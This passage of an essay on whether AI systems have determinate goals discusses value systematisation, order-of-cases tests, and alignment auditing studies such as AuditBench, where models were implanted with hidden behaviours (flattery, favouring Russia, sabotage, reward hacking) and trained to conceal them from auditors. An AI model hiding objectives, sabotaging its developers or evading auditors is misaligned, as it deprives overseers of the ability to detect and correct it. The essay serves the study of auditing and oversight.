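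The agent then combines its contextual goals, which Ruthenis calls value compilation. If two of them together keep some further feature steady, the agent adopts that feature as its goal and stops caring about the original two. Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, he decides that he values status, and he will now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which wouldn't have made sense to him as a child. Contextual goals with no such connection stay separate, and when they conflict, the agent weighs them by the strength of the heuristics behind them.

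Some of this is discovery, because the search doesn't have direct access to what a heuristic responds to, and more experiments can correct a wrong inference. The vain man's conclusion is harder to see as a discovery, because a love of comfort would have explained the cars and pillows about as well as a love of status. Ruthenis accepts that several unified goals may be consistent with the same heuristics.

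He also thinks the result can depend on the order in which an agent combines its values. Suppose someone likes looking at spiders and likes reading about them, but panics when one is nearby, and all three tendencies are equally strong. If this person lives where spiders are rare, they will probably conclude they like spiders. If they then move somewhere with many spiders, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a value they already hold. If they had lived among spiders from the start, they might have concluded only that spiders are quite interesting but frightening.

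Ruthenis gives several reasons why an agent would combine its values. Consulting a long list of heuristics is slow, conflicting goals make an agent work against itself, and an abstract goal can guide it in situations where its old habits don't apply. These are good reasons to have a unified goal, but they don't favour status over comfort. If nothing else about the man favours status either, his reflection has created a new goal.

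Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describes a similar process that he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who objects to lying, stealing and breaking promises might come to see all three as ways of harming people. Ngo compares this to science, where a new theory can include older laws as special cases.

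Systematising values is less like discovery than the comparison with physics suggests. A physicist can test a theory against a world that doesn't depend on their opinions, whereas someone who systematises their values can test the result only against their own reactions. These reactions are sometimes firm enough to show that the broader value is wrong. If the person still objects to a lie that harms nobody, harm wasn't all they cared about. If they have no settled reaction to harmless lies, only the simplicity of the broader value favours it, and different standards of simplicity may favour different values.

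### Changing the order of the cases

One way to test whether reflection discovers a goal or creates one is to give identical copies of a network the same new cases in different orders. Some copies could see the red cube first and others the blue ball, and each would then work out what its goal is. Suppose the copies reach different goals, and each still endorses its own after seeing all the cases and the other copies' reasoning. It would then be hard to maintain that the original network already had one of these goals and that reflection discovered it.

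The linear robot can't reflect, but a version that keeps learning shows what such a test can detect. Suppose it fetches anything that scores above 0.4. After meeting a new kind of item, it retrains until red balls score 1, the new items it fetched score 1 and the new items it left behind score 0. These are its weights on redness and roundness:

| Weights before the test | Final weights if it meets the cube first | Final weights if it meets the blue ball first |
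|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the robot fetches whichever new item it meets first, and retraining then makes it ignore the other one. With (0.9, 0.1), it ends up fetching red things in either order, so its original weights already determined the result. With (0.55, 0.45), the robot scored the cube higher than the blue ball from the beginning, but meeting the ball first still reversed its preference. So even when the order changes the result, the network may have started with a weak preference rather than none.

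This robot's weights also change during the test. Further training can replace even a definite goal; for example, it can teach a robot that seeks balls to fetch cubes instead. In a fair test of reflection, the developers would therefore freeze the weights and start each copy afresh. Any difference between copies would then have to come from the order of the cases or from random choices, and the developers would need to repeat each order many times to tell which.

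Someone who believes in a prior goal can reply that one order causes a mistake. If two detectives hear the evidence in different orders and name different suspects, it doesn't follow that nobody committed the crime. One of them may have heard a false alibi first and never stopped believing it.

Edwin's case suggests a way to check. When he sees the aeroplane in the air, he may assume that it is alive, and when he sees it on the ground, he may assume that it can't fly. Both assumptions are false, so either order might have misled him. Before he decides what to call it, someone could tell him that it isn't alive and that it can fly. If he then consistently refused to call it an ave, that would be good evidence that seeing it in the air first had misled him. If his answer depended on which fact he heard first, there would be much less reason to think that one of the answers was a mistake.

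Another sign of error is that only one group changes its mind. Suppose the copies that met the cube first decide that they are after red things, but switch to balls when they see all the cases, while the copies that met the blue ball first never switch to red things. The cube probably misled the first group. Stronger evidence would come from finding the faulty step, such as a false belief about the cube, and checking whether correcting that step changes a copy's conclusion.

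Ruthenis describes a more thorough check called decompiling, in which the agent goes back to its original heuristics and combines them again. He suggests that a capable enough model with frozen weights might always reach the same goal, whatever order it started with. Its conclusions would be only thoughts, which it could discard if they proved confused. In people, a new value becomes a habit and receives the reinforcement that would have gone to older habits, so an early conclusion is harder to undo.

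If Ruthenis is right about frozen models, there may be a definite fact about what such a model would conclude after enough thought, but that wouldn't prove it had the goal beforehand. All the copies have the same weights, so they share any habit of resolving ties. A habit of choosing colour when in doubt would lead every copy to red things, whatever the order, even if nothing else about the original network favoured red things over balls. So the test is more useful for casting doubt on a prior goal than for confirming one.

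Firm endorsement can also be misleading. Ruthenis expects some heuristics to interfere with reflection, for example by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. He also thinks an agent may adopt a ready-made ideology as a shortcut, even if it has little to do with the agent's original heuristics. A copy might then endorse its goal because something prevents it from reconsidering, and its confidence would show little about the original network's goals.

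Temporal externalism has an odd consequence when a community splits into two groups that go on to use a word in incompatible ways. Jackman says that neither group is then entitled to read its own usage back into the past, and that the word's original meaning was indeterminate. A merely possible split doesn't have this effect. If goals worked like this, a network's goal could be indeterminate because its copies gave different results, though it would have been definite if only one copy had run. This makes the view hard to apply to AI systems, since developers routinely run many copies of the same model.

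### Do language models become more consistent?

There is little evidence so far that longer reasoning makes a language model's behaviour more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that long attempts were less consistent than short ones, but the extra variation may come from mistakes in long calculations rather than unsettled aims. A model might also become less consistent while it explores a question and more consistent once it reaches a general principle.

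Continued training can spread a tendency widely without making it uniform. When Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions changed, but only in a minority of cases. If this was the beginning of a broader aim, the finetuning developed it only slightly.

Neither experiment varied the order in which a model was given cases that separate two possible goals. Researchers could do this with a frozen language model by starting a new conversation for each order. They would have to interpret the model's endorsement of a goal carefully, because a model that tends to agree with whatever has already appeared in a conversation would endorse almost any goal. As a precaution, they could give a fresh copy the arguments for both goals, without showing which order of cases led to each, and ask it to choose. They could then swap the order of the arguments to check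 whether it was choosing between the goals or just favouring the one it had read last.

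## What can a search for a model's true objective find?

Developers have to make release decisions before a model has reflected on every case it might meet, so many researchers look for its objective directly. Such a search usually assumes that the model has exactly one objective, and that this objective explains what the model does in many contexts and determines what would count as success in untested situations.

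A search can still partly succeed if a network's goal is indeterminate in some situations. Suppose the red-ball robot's goal is settled in the training room but not in front of the red cube. A search can then find a goal that correctly explains everything the robot does in the training room. It can't find out whether fetching the cube would be a success, because there is no fact about that. Nor can it identify a single objective, since "red things" and "balls" describe the robot's behaviour in that room equally well. If a network is a bundle of heuristics, with different rules governing its behaviour in the kitchen and the garage, there may be no single objective that explains what it does in both, even if it was trained in both rooms.

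### Auditing games

The best evidence that such searches can work comes from auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other people try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to seek high scores in unintended ways and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

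People can't repeat the same auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

AuditBench is a larger set of such models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, one of 14 behaviours each. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown it.

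They then trained the copies not to confess. Some learned only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while others were also penalised for confessing. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each test model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of the ten correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each test model with each set of tools.

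| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |

Tools that read or altered the network's internal activity helped with some models, but the best conversational tools always did better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned from documents and only imitated discreet answers, compared with 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from demonstrations and been penalised in training for confessing.

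Two of the tools made the agent do worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read the transcripts often tested hypotheses taken from them, such as that the model had a goal of preserving itself. Agents with chat alone almost never raised this idea. A search can therefore turn up an objective because the agent got the idea from a tool.

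All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, and the agent was told to identify it. The benchmark shows that auditors can often find an implanted aim. It doesn't measure how often they would mistakenly report one in a model with no particular aim, and an auditor who has to submit ten guesses will always name something.

A smaller test included models that the auditors should have cleared. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent. The pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The benign models may also have had goals of their own, so the study tested whether auditors could detect sabotage, not whether they could tell if a model had any objective at all.

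Auditing also finds patterns nobody implanted. Anthropic's agent found that the company's Claude 4 models tend to drift into talk of spiritual bliss. That is a real discovery about the models, but nobody has to decide whether they want spiritual bliss to make it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such unplanned quirks complicate their scoring, because an agent may report a genuine problem and still lose the auditing game. They also warn that real cases could be harder, because narrow finetuning may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerged diffusely.

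### Do the experimenters know the answer?

The experimenters know what data they trained the model on, but they can't fully determine its goal from that. In AuditBench, one implanted behaviour is that the model "secretly wants user to become attached" and steers conversations towards an emotional bond. To check that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues put each model in 50 scenarios and had another model rate how strongly its responses showed the behaviour. This is a good test of whether the model steers conversations, but a model that had only picked up a habit of talking about feelings could get the same score without having any goal concerning the user.

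The preference for Russia's interests is similar. If the model has something like a loyalty, it should also favour Russia when it quietly edits a trade agreement. If it has only learned how to talk in policy discussions, it may edit the agreement fairly. An auditor who answers "it favours Russia" wins the game in both cases.

Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for examples to test a deception detector. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, they need to know what the system believes and what it is trying to achieve.

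They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door open. The owner could help test which is true by being obviously sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not paying much attention to what the owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like a dog that whines out of habit than one that is trying to mislead.

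Roleplay makes labelling harder still. One benchmark asks a model to play a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this dishonest, yet Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was really in the situation. If it was only acting out a role, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

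They had hoped to avoid these problems by finetuning a model to hold a known false belief. But to check whether the finetuning had worked, they would need the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. If they also trained the model to hide the belief, they would remove much of the evidence that the model held it.

Smith and colleagues say that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish and possibly underdetermined. They come closest to calling such claims indeterminate in the footnote about the keycard, but even there they don't conclude that all of them are empty. On their pragmatic view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps us predict its behaviour, and many rival descriptions give poor predictions.

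This is a reasonable defence of coarse labels. There is a fact about whether a model changes its story when the user becomes suspicious, even if nothing settles exactly what false belief it was trying to create. Researchers can also measure some of what matters without a label, for example by varying how obvious it is that a model is being tested and recording whether its behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues mention this option but note that it would not strictly be a deception detector.

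### Goals and more detailed goals

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness. Under this measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a measure can't in general separate a goal from a more detailed version of it, because one can always add another condition to a goal's description. For example, a tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it within a certain time.

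A robot's goal might be to put red balls in the bin, or to put them there before midnight. If nobody has tested the robot after midnight, both goals predict the same decisions and get the same score. A test after midnight would probably separate them, so this doesn't yet show that the robot's goal is indeterminate. But we can always add another condition, and no finite series of tests can cover them all.

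A second problem is that a goal may make no difference in the situation being measured. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as it can. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is the highest score any mouse could get in that maze, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. Both problems suggest that such a score means little without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

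Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be read from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways.

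The experiment is weaker evidence than that suggests. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, and a classifier trained on at most 1,000 examples may never learn to ignore such differences. Running the networks on a few examples from each task would presumably show which task each had learned, so the weights did determine the task, even though this classifier couldn't read it from them. Still, the result suggests that a goal detector trained on some networks may fail on others.

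Rajcic and Søgaard say many researchers would answer that goal-directedness may be elusive in theory but is still useful to measure in practice. They are open to this, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They themselves propose running AI systems in realistic simulations, which they compare to the flight simulators used to train pilots, and observing features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. This method still doesn't solve the problem of untested situations. They acknowledge that a simulation will be relevant in future only if its designers can predict how people will be using AI then.

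### A log of beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) challenges researchers to build something more ambitious, a thought logger that would take a full description of an AI's workings and list its most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning the game, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

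Tools that detect which concepts are active in a network don't reveal its goals. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that intends to kill people and in one that intends not to. Current methods are also better suited to beliefs than to goals. Researchers can train a classifier to detect whether a game-playing network represents a certain square as occupied, because they can check the board, but they have no similar way to check the network's goals.

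*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects that there may be no unique log to recover. If an AI's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, then the contents of the log depend partly on which one the interpreter chooses.

For example, two logs for the chess program that has only ever won by checkmate could differ only in their first entry, with one listing the goal of winning and the other the goal of giving checkmate. Both logs would predict its moves equally well, except where it could win by letting its opponent run out of time.

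This objection depends on interpretationism, and the abstract presents rejecting that approach as one way out. Someone who thinks a goal is a particular kind of internal state can say that one of the two logs is right and we don't yet know which. Chalmers himself expects a good theory of content to consider what causes a state as well as what the state does, partly because theories based on use alone often leave content indeterminate in many ways.

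Considering a state's causes as well as its effects helps in many cases, but not with perfectly entangled proxies, which were always present together when the state became active in training. If the state also has the same effects whichever proxy it represents, its causes and effects don't determine which one that is.

A better reply is that a log doesn't need to be more precise than the system. Chalmers is willing to replace ordinary notions of belief and desire with more suitable ones. He suggests that a model whose answers change with the prompt may have no stable belief, only something like a belief relative to a context. He compares this to a human state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. A log could treat goals the same way and record that the chess program is trying to win by checkmate, without specifying whether its goal is the win or the checkmate.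 That entry would be true and useful for most games, but developers couldn't use it to determine the program's goal in the one kind of game where the difference matters.

### What auditors could report about the robot

So auditors can still look for a goal within a stated range of situations. They can list the goals that remain eligible, find inputs on which those goals disagree, and predict directly what the system will do there. For the red-ball robot, a report of this kind might begin as follows:

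| Range of situations | Goals that fit | A case that separates them | What the robot does in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training room | red things; balls; red balls only; anything red or ball-shaped | a red cube and a blue ball | fetches the cube, leaves the ball |
| Rooms with balls and cubes of both colours, in white light | red things; things that look red to the camera | a white cube under a red lamp | fetches the cube |

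The auditors can fill in the last column without a theory of goals, by running the network on images of the white cube and seeing what it does. They can then switch on a white light. If the robot puts the cube down and looks for something red, that is some reason to say that it wanted red things and had made a mistake. If it carries on to the bin, "things that look red" fits better, although a robot that wanted red things but never checked what it was carrying would do the same. The auditors may have to leave both goals on the list.

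They can still help the developers choose a remedy. The developers don't need to know whether fetching the cube was a mistake to choose between giving the robot better eyesight and giving it a different goal. They could retrain a copy of the robot to see corners more clearly and check whether it still fetches red cubes. If it doesn't, the remedy works, whatever the right description of the original robot was.

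Finding the cases that separate several goals is easy when the only features are colour and shape, but hard when the system is a language model. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) offer a probabilistic way to find them. They compare a language model's outputs before and after training that makes it less toxic, and treat the later outputs as preferred. They then infer a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain this preference, rather than choosing the best one. Each new batch of outputs normally narrows the distribution, and they flag any prompt on which the remaining reward functions disagree.

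They measure this disagreement by splitting the uncertainty about a choice into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty under each goal + disagreement between goals

Suppose an auditor thinks that "red things" and "balls" are equally likely to be the robot's goal, and that the robot does what its goal recommends 95 per cent of the time. The auditor's uncertainty about which goal the robot has is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about whether the robot will follow its goal in a given choice is about 0.29 bits.

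| Item | Chance of fetching if the goal is red things | Chance of fetching if the goal is balls | Average chance | Disagreement between goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits |
| Red cube | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| Blue ball | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| Grey box | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 bits |

The auditor is unsure about the cube mostly because the two goals lead to different predictions for it, so the cube is the item to test next. The method only compares goals that the auditor has thought of, or that the chosen features can express. If neither goal on the list is close to the true one, both may lead to the same confident but wrong prediction.

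Bou and colleagues take a shrinking distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is going away, but entangled proxies can make this measure misleading. Suppose the auditor describes the robot's goal with one weight for redness and one for roundness, and starts with independent uncertainty about them, each with a variance of 1. The robot then fetches a hundred red balls, and each time the auditor gets a reading of the sum of the two weights, with noise of variance 1. The variance of the sum falls from 2 to about 0.01, but the variance of the difference stays at exactly 2 because the red balls provide no information about it. The distribution has shrunk a great deal, yet the auditor knows no more about the cube than before.

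To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which could make things worse. In this example, that approximation would give each weight a variance of about 0.01, and the difference between them a variance of about 0.02 instead of 2. The auditor would report with great confidence that the robot values redness and roundness equally, despite never having seen one without the other. Features of real text are rarely correlated so perfectly, but the more closely they are correlated, the more false confidence the approximation creates.

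A 50 per cent chance that the robot is after balls makes sense if it is after one thing or the other and the auditor doesn't know which. If there is no fact about which goal it has, the 50 per cent isn't the probability of anything, and it would be more accurate to report that both goals remain eligible. Probabilities still make sense for what the robot will do, since the auditor can check those predictions.

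Direct predictions also let the auditors state clearly how much they know. If they draw 300 situations at random from the stated range and the robot acts acceptably in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would act unacceptably in less than 1 per cent of that range. This calculation does not apply to situations outside the range.

Choosing the range is therefore a large part of the work. The AuditBench model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers would look normal to an auditor who tested it on ordinary users. When the auditing agent could only chat with the model, it rarely caught the behaviour. It did much better with one tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users the model wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the agent where to look. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16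 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Settling the matter by training

If nothing settles what the robot's goal is when it meets the cube, its developers can train it until something does. They want it to fetch only red balls, so they add red cubes and blue balls to the training room and give no reward for fetching either.

The linear robot can't learn this. The cube forces its weight on redness to 0 and the blue ball forces its weight on roundness to 0, and then a red ball scores 0 too. The developers could add a third weight:

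score = w₁ × redness + w₂ × roundness + w₃ × redness × roundness

The cube and the blue ball still push the first two weights to 0, but the red ball now pushes the third to 1. If the developers train for long enough, the final weights no longer depend on the starting weights. The robot has a signal for objects that are both red and round, and it no longer fetches something for its colour or shape alone.

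Larger networks also respond to training data that distinguishes between proxies. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to change what the agent did. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when users in the finetuning examples explicitly asked for the insecure code.

Developers can also describe what they want, which lets them cover cases for which they have no examples. AuditBench provides some evidence that this can work, although its researchers were instilling bad behaviour. They trained some copies of Llama on invented documents that described PRISM-4, rather than on demonstrations. When the researchers later told these copies that they were PRISM-4, they showed the described behaviour. They were also more likely to admit to it than the copies trained on demonstrations, perhaps because the documents had given them a description to repeat.

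Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stewart Slocum and others, which found that training on descriptions doesn't always give a model the intended belief, especially if the belief is implausible. A written specification also depends on what its words mean. "Fetch red balls, but never cubes" covers a cube the robot has never seen, if the robot understands language, but it doesn't settle what to do with a cube whose corners have worn away.

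Recent work suggests that developers can train away many specific problems once they have a test for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

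Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that these tests are only proxies for misalignment in the real world, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. If a model is rewarded for honesty only in situations that resemble tests, its good scores fit both a goal of being honest and a goal of being honest only when someone seems to be checking. To separate the two, the developers would need to reward honesty during training in situations that the model can't recognise as tests.

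New separations can always arise, and how many the developers have to deal with depends on how the network generalises. Suppose items have ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible kinds. If the robot's score is a weighted sum of the ten features, ten well-chosen kinds are enough to fix all its weights. If it can learn a separate response to each kind, the developers would have to show it all 1,024. Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases.

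No list of features is complete, either. After the extra training, an orange ball with a redness of 0.5 would score 0.5, and nothing in the training room showed whether that should be enough. If every red ball in the room was made of rubber, the developers haven't determined what the robot should do with a red glass ball.

### How much do rare contexts matter?

Turner thinks this worry often rests on a mistake about values. In his view, someone who values sweets has thousands of small influences on their decisions, such as an urge to reach for a sweet when they see one or to plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry. If a few of these were removed, or applied in different situations, the person would still value sweets. Similarly, two pupils may both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. Neither pupil's values need to give the right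 answer in every imaginable situation.

He adds that a system able to think about itself will tend to avoid situations in which it would act badly by its own standards. His example is a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house and try to change.

This is a good reply to the demand that an AI's values be perfect, but it helps less with indeterminate goals. The man has settled values outside the house, and what he does inside it is wrong by those values. The red-ball robot's goal in the training room gives no reason for or against fetching the cube, so even a robot that could think about itself would have no reason of its own to avoid cubes. Avoiding a context also requires recognising it in advance, which is hardest for contexts nobody foresaw.

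Small differences in values can also become important as a system gets more options. A critic of Turner imagines a child whose parents wanted him to value working hard, but who came to value challenges that require hard work. He does well at school at first, but once he can choose his own courses, he picks harder and harder ones until his grades collapse. His values differed from what his parents wanted all along, but this didn't affect his grades until he could choose his courses.

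Whether an unsettled goal is tolerable therefore depends on what the system can do and which situations it is likely to reach. If a household robot finds one red cube a year and brings it back to the bin, its owner can take it out. But the rarity of a situation in training offers little reassurance if the system can choose its own situations or if people are trying to trick it. A model may get only one chance to act without oversight, and developers can't safely test what it would do by letting that happen.
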